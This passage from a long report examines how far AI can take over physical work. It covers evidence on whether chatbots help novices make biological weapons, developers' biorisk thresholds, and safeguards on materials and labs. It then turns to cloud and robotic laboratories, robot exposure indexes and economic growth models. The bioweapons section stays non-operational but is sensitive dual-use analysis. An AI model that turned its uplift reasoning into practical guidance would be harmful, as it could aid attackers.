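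Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who study past weapons programmes, argued long before chatbots that lack of information is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the argument in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* and later discussed it in relation to AI on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, much of which scientists leave out of written instructions because they no longer notice it. This knowledge passes from person to person, and a team can lose it when people leave or the work moves to another site. Vogel has similarly argued that analysts who look only at published information and available materials miss the people and working conditions that make an experiment succeed.

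The main evidence is that governments with money, scientists and written instructions still struggled to produce biological weapons. In one Soviet case, a production plant received detailed documents and samples from the institute that had developed a weapon, but still needed five years and visits from members of the original team to produce it. A few untrained people with a chatbot should have more trouble than a state did.

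Some of these failures, though, may reflect how badly governments ran the weapons programmes rather than how hard the skills were to learn. The programmes ran in secret and under political pressure, often with poor management, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts organisation among the obstacles.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work. But making an explosive differs from biological work, and one success doesn't show how many people tried and failed.

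Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object to the term "tacit knowledge" because it can mean either rare expertise or the basic competence that any trained student acquires, and only rare expertise is a strong barrier. They and their co-authors at SecureBio, who have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, think biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on other people's inexperience.

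Critics also expect the barrier to weaken over time. Models give better advice than they did in 2025. Video can show things that text describes poorly, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Companies increasingly sell laboratory work as a service, so customers need less skill themselves. According to an article from the University of Cambridge, automation and standard methods could also erode the barrier, even if AI's own contribution is not transformative.

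About 94 percent of the trial's participants did not complete the core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and eight weeks to try. Nine people did complete them without a teacher, and five of those nine had no AI. Inexperience stops most people, which is somewhat reassuring when few people try, but less so when a single success would be a disaster.

### How developers judge the risk

AI companies set thresholds in advance and add safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has crossed one, without waiting for proof that it helps people do harm. In July 2025, while the trial was still running, Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent was the first product OpenAI had classified as "high" for biological risk. More than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) put that model in the same category. Anthropic uses a similar pair of thresholds in its September 2026 system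 card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Help with known threats | Help with new threats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Meaningful help for a novice: treated as met, as a precaution | Help for an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the whole job without a person: not met |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background: met | Replacing the rare expert talent that new weapons require: not met, with "some uncertainty" |

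Like Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. But it measures this mostly with four written tests. Astra passed the mark on three of them, and OpenAI thinks two of those three may now be too easy to be informative.

Astra's pass on one test also depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The company trains its models to decline some dangerous questions, and it scores every refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating the models. That raised Astra's score on the test from 63 to 90 percent, above the pass mark of 80. Without the adjustment, Astra would have passed two of the four tests. This is a sensible way to find an upper limit, but it doesn't measure what a novice could do with the model. OpenAI writes in the card that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this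 conclusion."

A skill that someone can fully express in a multiple-choice question is no longer tacit, so written tests of tacit knowledge are limited. They may show whether a model knows what experienced scientists know about their mistakes, but they can't show whether a beginner who reads the answer can carry it out. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years, examines how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk.

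In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had updated the threshold by August, so its June and September verdicts may not be directly comparable.

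MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic's verdict depends on tests that take a lot of human labour. As far as the group knew, Anthropic had not introduced any new automated tests for the higher threshold since May.

Trials with older models can't settle these questions. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to METR, and companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and preparing to release it. The trial also tested only whether AI helps novices with established work. It is at most indirect evidence about Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns expert teams attempting something new. Such teams are harder to recruit, and their success is harder to define.

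Even so, the senior author, writing for METR, says the trial surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also established how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about, and later trials can use that rate for comparison. The developers' higher ratings are consistent with these results. The researchers asked whether they could show that AI helps, while the companies ask whether they can be sure it doesn't, and thin evidence can't establish either.

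### Safeguards on materials, services and laboratories

The trial gave every participant a stocked laboratory, so it says nothing about how hard it is to get one. Safeguards on materials and services act on exactly that stage. Roughly, the expected number of successes is

N × a × h

where N is the number of people who try, a is the share who obtain what they need, and h is the share of those who then do the work successfully. If AI multiplies h by 1.4, the trial's pooled estimate, cutting a by about 30 percent would cancel the effect. At the top of the plausible range, 2.62, it would take a cut of about 60 percent. The calculation assumes that AI changes neither N nor a, which may be too optimistic, but it shows that better control of materials can make up for weaker protection from inexperience.

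Suppliers of sensitive materials, and companies that do laboratory work for others, check who their customers are and what they are ordering. The growth of commercial services reduces the skill a customer needs, but it also creates more points at which a company can refuse an order or report it. These checks work whichever AI model a customer has used, if any, but they need nearly every supplier to take part.

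Safeguards inside AI models are harder to target at misuse, because the same biology is useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work with obvious potential for misuse (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic handles the problem partly by controlling access to two versions of one model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

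No single measure covers every kind of attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. The analysts think cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state, which other countries have to deter.

Legitimate laboratories also need oversight. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. If AI leads more people to attempt ambitious experiments, some will be hobbyists or staff at poorly funded laboratories who lack proper safety systems. Most of the novices in the trial failed, but a failed experiment with dangerous materials can still cause harm. Automated laboratories raise a similar question because the person requesting an experiment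 may have no laboratory skill, although people still build, supply and repair these laboratories (Turner, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, 2026).

Governments have started to spend money on defence. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million of public money and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, well under one percent of that amount. The senior author, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about every six months and says the main shortage is people able to run them.

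The same author wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop. A company could tolerate a somewhat higher risk until the next trial's results are available if it can still tighten the rules on a model it controls. It can't tighten them once it has published a model for anyone to download, so protection against misuse of those models has to come mostly from checks on materials, services and laboratories.

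## Can robots and remotely operated laboratories take over the physical steps?

A physical step becomes computer-executable when someone at a computer can order it and get the result back, while a machine or paid staff elsewhere do the handling. Doctors already order blood tests this way. The customer then does less physical work, but the economy as a whole may not. If the invented researcher from the first section buys her laboratory work from a company, her task share rises from 0.6 to nearly 1, but a technician at the company spends those hours at the bench. Total physical work falls only if the company does the job in fewer hours, usually with machines.

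### How an order becomes data

A cloud laboratory sells experiments over the internet. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* compares it with cloud computing, in which customers rent machines they never see (Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, use the company Emerald Cloud Lab as their main example). An order goes through roughly these steps:

1. The customer describes the experiment on a web page or in code.
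2. The laboratory's software checks that its instruments can do the job and schedules it.
3. Staff or robots fetch the materials, load the instruments and start them.
4. The instruments record the measurements.
5. The customer downloads the data and decides what to order next.

In a self-driving laboratory, a program also does the fifth step. By King's definition, the system must choose the experiments and interpret the results within a defined field, so automated equipment alone doesn't qualify. His robot scientist Eve worked this way on early drug discovery. Its predecessor, Adam, tested competing hypotheses about yeast genes.

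*Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) describes one such laboratory at the Boston company Ginkgo Bioworks. One-armed robots stand in glass cases, and a track carries equipment between them. A large screen shows each robot's schedule for the day. Current projects include microbes for better fertiliser and proteins that help to make snow.

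Running such a laboratory from software is harder than running a data centre. Yang and colleagues point out that manufacturers don't agree on basic commands. Some centrifuges take a speed in revolutions per minute, while others take a force relative to gravity, and converting one to the other depends on the part that holds the tubes. Instruments also drift out of calibration, and nobody can undo a step that has used up a chemical or contaminated a sample. The researchers wrote software that checks the state of the equipment, then turns a short description of an experiment into commands for each device. They tested it themselves in only one laboratory, a battery lab at the University of Michigan, and report that running a real experiment there took much less human effort than with the old scripts.

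People still restock supplies, load samples, carry them between instruments that no track connects, clean up, and replace worn parts. Customers who want to test their own material have to ship it to the laboratory. Staff can sometimes fix software faults remotely, as the title *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) suggests, but someone has to be in the room to clear a jammed plate.

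Cloud laboratories suit samples that fit standard containers and experiments that many customers want. The neuroscience student who trains rats for six months can't order that work from one. Public funding may widen the range of experiments available. The U.S. National Science Foundation has launched a $100 million programme for a national network of cloud laboratories that AI can program. Biosecurity experts want laboratory services to check their customers, and those checks would have to cover orders placed through this network too.

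### Two sets of experiments that AI directed

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project at Ginkgo's laboratory to find a cheaper mixture of biological ingredients for cell-free synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots made and measured them, and the model used the results to propose the next batch. After six rounds and about 36,000 recipes, the cost of producing the protein had fallen by 40 percent.

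This is a real but narrow improvement in a physical process. It covers one test protein and one version of the method, and people still handled the ingredients and improved the protocol. It is also unclear how much of the saving came from GPT-5's judgement. With about 6,000 tests a round, an ordinary optimisation program might have found a cheaper recipe too. Finding out would require giving both the same robots and the same number of tests.

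The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory drew much sharper criticism. It is used to make inorganic compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Software proposes a recipe, and robot arms mix the powders, heat them in a furnace and measure the product with X-rays. Another program analyzes the X-ray pattern to check whether the target compound has formed. In 2023 the laboratory's builders reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

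A group that included the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They believed that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds, whose atoms are arranged less regularly than the calculations had assumed. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

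Critics of the A-Lab mostly objected to the part of its work done on a computer. The robots mixed, heated and measured powders for 17 days, but the software then misidentified what they had made. A laboratory that runs all night produces more measurements than anyone has time to check, so weak interpretation software can do more damage there than in an ordinary laboratory. King lists automated error among the dangers of AI scientists.

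### What robots can do outside the laboratory

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. They considered only robots that can perceive their surroundings and act without a person or a fixed script controlling them, which rules out most factory robots. They rated 14 tasks:

| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |
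| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects precisely, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting parcels, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Taking a person through a large building, delivering food |
| Commercial use | Picking items in a warehouse, underwater inspection |

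Robots are better at moving around than at handling things. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course and still arrive, but if it is ten centimetres off when reaching for a glass, it will miss the glass or knock it over. Warehouse picking is the exception, with roboticists putting reliability above 99 percent. In a warehouse, the company can design the space around the robot, and each pick is simple.

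Most of the hands-on expert work in earlier sections is more like the tasks in the second row. One robot inserted four kinds of computer connector without failing, but took 27 seconds for each. Another, from the company Physical Intelligence, took about five times as long as a person to open a lock with a key. Its average success rate across a set of similarly hard tasks was about 52 percent.

Rivière and Denain worry more about transfer than speed, since a slow robot can work 20 hours a day. Transfer is a robot's ability to apply what it has learned to new objects or places, and most demonstrations don't test it. It matters less in a laboratory that handles the same plates in the same room every day than on a building site, so cloud laboratories are among the easier places to put a robot.

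The review's findings on inspection are encouraging. Commercial underwater vehicles already film pipes and cables that divers would otherwise have to inspect, and a $29,000 drone can fly inside boilers and mine shafts without satellite positioning. Civil engineers' physical work is mostly inspection, so robots may take over more of it than of a mechanic's, though they still can't repair the faults they find.

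The ratings may be out of date. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, such as spreading peanut butter and using a key, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. A Physical Intelligence robot completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The robot had no sense of touch, and its model was trained on recordings of people steering it through each task hundreds of times.

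Holson used to think useful home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He doesn't expect the remaining progress to be quick, because a different table, different lighting or a different sock might still make the robot fail. He estimates that each step towards working in more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data.

### AI at the controls

Robots also need someone to set them up and program them, and AI has become very good at this. In August 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment called Project Fetch, in which two teams of four had to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The participants were Anthropic researchers and engineers, none with much experience with robots. Only one team could use Claude.

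Anthropic repeated most of the tasks in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands. Both human teams had completed four of the tasks, including connecting to the robot's camera and laser distance sensor, in 361 minutes without Claude and 181 minutes with it. Opus 4.7 took under 10 minutes on average (Ilie, Freeman and Troy 2026, *Project Fetch*). It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

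Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It could detect the ball and steer the robot behind it, but it pushed too clumsily to bring the ball back. The human volunteers had also failed to write a program for this, though after some practice they could push the ball back with a hand-held controller. They watched the ball drift and corrected the next push, which Ilie and colleagues think Claude struggled to do. A colleague with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch, and the team expects that current models could do it with more time and better tools.

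The large speed-up comes from comparing novices with a model trained on text about robot software, and it would be smaller against a robotics engineer. But novices are the relevant comparison for a laboratory scientist. Someone who has bought a robot arm and can't get it to work with the camera may now be able to do so in minutes.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic study, shows that a language model's success with a robot depends heavily on how it controls the machine. The models were given kitchen jobs to do with a simulated robot arm, such as putting a plate on the stove. When they chose each movement of the gripper themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of the jobs. They did far better when they supervised a separate network already trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements. But the pair still did worse than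 the trained network alone, except on tasks the network couldn't do by itself.

Part of the difficulty is speed. Keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 decisions a second, and the models made fewer than one, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the model chose its next move. An arm bolted to a bench doesn't need to balance, and they name laboratory automation as a plausible early use. For now, it makes sense for a language model to plan the work and write the software, and for a specialised network or a fixed program to move the arm.

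### Scoring jobs for exposure to robots

Two research groups have recently estimated how exposed occupations are to robots, as Tyna Eloundou's team did for language models. They asked different questions, and their answers for expert work differ considerably.

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, started from the capabilities that robotics is trying to achieve. They used an AI model to condense 78 documents into 16 of these capabilities, such as grasping, moving over terrain and sensing force. A language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 human abilities in O\*NET. The sum of an ability's 16 ratings is its relatedness, R, which is 7.00 for manual dexterity and 0.31 for written expression.

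An occupation's exposure E is the average of these numbers, weighted by how much the occupation needs each ability:

E = (R₁w₁ + R₂w₂ + … + R₅₂w₅₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅₂)

To get an ability's weight w, the researchers divide its importance by 5 and its required level by 7, the tops of the two O\*NET scales, and multiply the results. Suppose, for simplicity, that jobs used only the two abilities above. A technician who needs dexterity with importance 4 and level 3.5 has a dexterity weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If her writing weight is 0.3, her E is about 4.1. A professor with weights of 0.1 for dexterity and 0.8 for writing has an E of about 1.1. The researchers then rescale the scores of all 774 occupations to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

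They call the result an upper bound because it ignores cost, regulation and whether today's robots can do the work. The top 20 occupations include hand sewers and airline pilots, though robots are not about to replace either. The formula also adds up capabilities separately, so it can't represent tasks that need several at once, as much bench work does. A person placing a tissue sample, for example, has to see it, feel it and adjust her grip at the same time, so having two of these abilities doesn't make a robot two-thirds capable of the task.

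Scores from a second language model had a correlation of 0.98 with the original scores. But Sartor and colleagues recommend using the index only to rank occupations, because they found that the language model and human raters gave scores at different levels.

In Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff asked, for each physical task in O\*NET, whether some robot demonstrated today can perform it. They found that robots can perform about three-quarters of physical tasks, and that those tasks make up 34 percent of American working hours. Physical work as a whole would then make up about 46 percent of hours, close to the 42 percent of task statements that GPT-5 labeled as physical.

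Three-quarters sounds far too high beside the Epoch review because it includes tasks that a robot can do only on an assembly line built for the purpose. 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on the study, explains that the researchers graded settings from such lines, through fairly orderly places like warehouses, to unpredictable ones like roads. Robots can do most of the counted tasks only in limited settings. As Rivière and Denain warn, a demonstration in one place is weak evidence about performance in another.

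The figure is much lower once cost is counted, as Anthropic estimates that robots are cheaper than people for just 0.3 percent of tasks. If robot prices keep falling by about 3 percent a year, the share would reach 10 percent in 40 years, when robots would cost roughly 30 percent of today's price. The Korean report gives welding as an example. A robot with a camera can weld, but someone also has to move large parts, climb ladders and check the joints, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as a welder.

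The 40-year estimate assumes that the old price trend continues. Sartor and colleagues note that installing a robot, fitting it into the work and programming it remain large barriers compared with the price of the machine. Project Fetch suggests that AI could quickly reduce the programming work. A forecast based on hardware prices may therefore be too slow, though nobody yet knows by how much.

### Who is exposed to robots and who to language models

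Robots and language models affect nearly opposite groups of workers. Sartor and colleagues compared their index with an established index of exposure to language models. Across 22 job families, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would mean exactly reversed. The table gives average scores for the families closest to this report's subject and two others for contrast. A score of zero represents the average occupation.

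| Job family | Exposure to robots | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Architecture and engineering | −0.24 | 0.82 |
| Life, physical and social science | −0.71 | 0.93 |
| Law | −1.43 | 1.39 |

Healthcare practitioners are near the average on both measures, which fits a group that spends the day switching between patients and screens. Scientists and engineers appear to have little exposure to robots, but these averages mix very different jobs. The science job family includes economists as well as laboratory technicians, and the technicians do most of the physical handling.

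Anthropic estimates that robots or language models could affect tasks that take up about 80 percent of working time. The remaining tasks are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack, and they include a good deal of hands-on expert work. Nursing and general repair score low because current robots can do little of either, even in a tightly controlled space.

The two robot indexes disagree about repair. Sartor and colleagues score installation and repair as one of the most exposed job families, while the Anthropic rating is much lower. Both can be right, because repair is manual work that good enough robots would change a lot, but each broken machine is a new problem in an awkward place, which is what robots handle worst. The Anthropic rating is the better guide for the next few years. The Sartor score is an upper bound, more useful for identifying which jobs could change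 if robots suddenly improve.

Automation will probably affect technicians in the same occupation differently. A laboratory that runs the same test on thousands of samples can justify a robot and a track, and many large hospital laboratories have had them for years. A technician who prepares a few unusual samples a week is much harder to replace, because the cost of setting up the robot is spread over so few samples. Cloud laboratories could change that by pooling small orders from many customers until there are enough to justify automation. They would take over routine bench work from university laboratories first, while the unusual, delicate jobs would stay there.

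Anthropic found that over the last 50 years, wages and employment fell further in jobs more exposed to robots than in others. Trade and other changes hit many of the same jobs, so robots may not explain all of the difference. The same study estimates that each year robots become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they couldn't do before. At that rate, they would need about 34 years to learn half of what is left. Robots completed Holson's challenges much sooner than he expected, but those were demonstrations, and laboratories would still need technicians to load, check and mend the machines.

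## How much does the remaining physical work limit the gains?

As long as laboratories need technicians to load and repair the machines, faster desk work can speed them up only so far. The limit is easy to calculate for a single project. For a whole economy, it depends on how well extra desk work can substitute for scarce physical work, which nobody has measured directly. Published estimates of how much US output would grow if AI did all the country's computer work range from less than 20 percent to more than tenfold.

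### One project

Suppose a share p of a project's calendar time goes on computer work and the rest on physical work or waiting. If AI makes the computer work k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (p/k + 1 − p)

Even if the computer work becomes instant, this factor can't exceed 1/(1 − p). Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same point in 1967 about computers with several processors. A project that is half computer work can go at most twice as fast, and one that is nine-tenths computer work at most ten times as fast. The first improvements in desk work bring most of the benefit. In the half-and-half project, making desk work ten times as fast gives a factor of 1.8, and making it ten times faster again adds less than 0.2. The invented clinical trial from the section on science had six months of desk work out of 44, so its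 limit is about 1.16.

Only computer work that holds up the next step counts towards p, so time sheets are a poor guide to it. The invented researcher spends 60 percent of her hours at a desk, which would suggest a limit of 2.5, but she does much of that work while the instrument runs, so the real limit is lower. Time sheets can also understate p. If a finished dataset sits for four months because the one person who can analyse it is busy, those months count towards p, even if the analysis itself takes a week.

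The formula also keeps the physical part fixed, but AI may shrink it. If better predictions let the half-and-half project skip half its experiments, instant desk work makes it four times as fast instead of twice. Staff with less paperwork could also run more projects at once. Each trial would still take 38 months, but a company could start more of them if it found the patients, hospitals and nurses. Physical work therefore limits the number of results each year less than it limits how soon each result arrives. How much less depends on whether people can add physical work or do without some of it.

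### Epoch AI's formula for the economy

Epoch AI estimated the effect of automating all remote work with a formula that economists commonly use for two inputs:

Y = A[aR^r + (1 − a)N^r]^(1/r)

- Y is the economy's output.
- A is overall productivity, meaning how much a given set of workers produces.
- R is the amount of remote labour, by people or AI.
- N is the amount of non-remote labour.
- a is the weight of remote work in output.
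- r sets how easily one kind of labour can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2 and remote work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to physical work, employers use about 2 percent more remote work for every hour of physical work. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Epoch AI illustrates the difference with two historical cases. As farming became more productive, its share of the American economy shrank to one or two percent, because people wanted only so much food. When machines took over spinning and weaving in Britain, the textile industry grew into a key part of the economy.

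R, N and Y are measured in units that make each equal 1 today. Epoch AI sets a at 0.34, the share of task statements that GPT-4o labeled as remote. It multiplies remote labour by 100 to 1,000 and assumes that about half of the displaced remote workers move to physical jobs. So 17 of every 100 workers move, which raises the number doing physical work from 66 to 83 and N from 1 to 1.26.

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). Setting R to 100 and N to 1.26 gives 1.9, so output almost doubles. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes R^0.34 × N^0.66, which gives 5.6. With an elasticity of 10, r is 0.9 and output rises to 31 times its original level. The next table adds three variations of this calculation.

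| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the remote labour, half the displaced workers moving | Output with 1,000 times, half moving | Output with 100 times, nobody moving | Remote work's share of income in the first case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12 | 4.8 | 34% |
| 10 | 31 | about 300 | 31 | 96% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times more AI adds almost nothing, and much of the gain comes from people changing jobs. If nobody moves, then however much remote labour there is, output can't rise above 1/(1 − a) times its present level, where a is the remote share. That ceiling is 1.5 for a share of 34 percent, and 1.9 for the 46 percent of wages that Dingel and Neiman found in jobs people can do at home. The limit for a single project has the same formula, because the times of successive steps add up and an elasticity of 0.5 combines inputs in the same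 way. At elasticities of 1 or more there is no ceiling.

In this formula, a should be a share of value, but the 34 percent is a share of task statements. The rough adjustment for pay in the section on single tasks gave about 40 percent of wages. The formula also leaves out machines, buildings and land, whose owners receive most of the roughly one-third of American output that isn't paid as wages. If 34 percent of wages pays for remote work, that is about 23 percent of output, and the ceiling at 0.5 falls to 1.3. Investors would presumably add buildings and machines over time, so this lower ceiling fits the first few years better than the long run.

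The assumption that half the displaced workers move is also generous in the short run, because the formula counts a former accountant on her first day at a building site as equal to an experienced electrician. Digital workers also depend on physical work. By Epoch AI's own estimate, running ten billion of them would take computing power equal to about 250 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and people would have to build the factories, data centres and power stations.

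Epoch AI thinks the formula omits an effect that would make the gains larger. In the formula, doubling both inputs exactly doubles output, but historically, larger populations have also produced more inventions, which made everyone more productive.

### What the pandemic showed about substitution

Epoch AI considers an elasticity of 0.5 unrealistically low and prefers values far above 1, mainly because of what happened in 2020. About a third of American workers switched to working from home that spring. If remote work were a poor replacement for in-person work, output should have collapsed. It fell by only 9.2 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that drop came from millions of people who stopped working altogether.

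To see how the inference works, suppose that five of every 100 workers were remote before the pandemic and 35 during it, with equal pay and no job losses. The formula predicts that output falls by 28 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 4 percent if it is 10. The actual fall was much closer to the second prediction, even before accounting for job losses. Epoch AI fitted the formula to American data going back to 2008 and estimated an elasticity of 12.9. It warns readers to take the estimate with "a huge grain of salt", since the data cover one country and the model isn't robust.

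Epoch AI also describes another possible explanation for the same facts. Much office work may have been remote-capable all along, and people came in because it made them slightly more productive. Output would then hold up when they went home, whatever the elasticity. Epoch AI argues that it hardly matters which explanation is right, because a larger share of remote-capable work also leaves more for AI to take over.

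The size of the gain depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between remote and physical work. If it is 0.5 and half the displaced workers move to physical work, remote work would have to make up three-quarters of the economy before automating it could raise output tenfold. The highest estimate in the section on single tasks, 58 percent for tasks that need no hands, gives a factor of about four. A factor of 31 requires a high elasticity, and if the rival reading of 2020 is right, that year is no evidence for one.

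The rival reading also fits better with what people did that spring. Accountants who went home kept doing the same accounts, and most builders and nurses who stayed in work still had to turn up. Very little desk work took the place of physical work. The pandemic was a good test of where desk work can happen, but it didn't test what 100 times as much accounting would be worth with the same number of builders. The test was also short, and some of the apparent success came from using up stocks built up earlier, as when scientists wrote up old data. Official output figures may also have missed a fall in quality, for example when a video call replaced a physical examination.

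Epoch AI also draws on research into how well workers with and without a college education replace each other. A review of 682 estimates of this elasticity of substitution, from 72 studies, found that most fell between 1 and 3. After allowing for journals' tendency to publish lower estimates, the reviewers suggested a value closer to 4. With an elasticity of 4, the formula gives a 26-fold increase in output.

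College education is a weak stand-in for remote work, however. Surgeons and registered nurses are highly educated and work with their hands, while many call-centre workers have no degree and could work from anywhere. The estimates also come from economies in which the mix of graduates and non-graduates changed gradually. The formula holds the elasticity constant however far the mix shifts, but nobody has seen what happens when one kind of work becomes 100 times as plentiful.

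### Economies with weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for the elasticity, which is lower than even Epoch AI's pessimistic case. In their model, output depends on many tasks, and each one is essential. Even with unlimited amounts of every other task, output could be no larger than the remaining task allowed. They call such tasks weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

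If AI made tasks worth a share s of output infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(e / (1 − e))

where e is the elasticity. At 0.5 the exponent is 1, which gives the same ceiling as before. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so free and unlimited software would add about 2 percent at 0.5 and under 1 percent at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of all pay, or a third of output, goes to cognitive work that AI could do. Automating all of it adds 18 percent to output at 0.3 and 50 percent at 0.5, and makes output 3.4 times as large at 0.75. Even if AI and robots did 95 percent of tasks infinitely well, the formula gives a factor of only about 3.6 at 0.3.

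These figures assume that displaced workers don't take up other work. If half of them do, as in Epoch AI's scenario, output rises by about 50 percent instead of 20 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. More of that gain comes from the people who changed jobs than from the AI.

Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for a low elasticity. The first is research on how well machines replace workers. A review of that research puts the elasticity at 0.3, and more recent studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these values as upper limits because firms can respond to cheaper machines by giving them new tasks, so the values overstate how easily one task can replace another. The second reason is the history of computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income paid for computers and related technology fell from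 about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, much as farming's share fell in Epoch AI's comparison.

The computer evidence is the more persuasive of the two, because it concerns a cognitive input that became enormously cheaper. But people have mostly used computers within existing jobs, and an AI agent that does a whole remote job might replace other work more easily. The research on machines and workers isn't about desk work and physical work. Like Epoch AI, Jones and Tonetti had to use an elasticity estimated for a related question.

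Some of Jones and Tonetti's weak links are not physical. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, caring for a confused patient at night and negotiating a delicate business deal. Of these, the negotiation may require only a telephone.

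They find that most productivity growth since 1950 has come from machines taking over more tasks. If machines had kept improving but had never taken on any task that people still did in 1950, 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They had to ask ChatGPT's research tool how many tasks machines did in each period, and they call this a "heroic measurement". The finding suggests that robots able to do new physical tasks would eventually add more to productivity than further improvement at desk tasks that AI already does well.

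Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, American incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches about 6 percent a year by 2030 and almost 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk give somewhat faster versions of these simulations, with growth reaching 13 percent a year by 2040 in the computer-like case.

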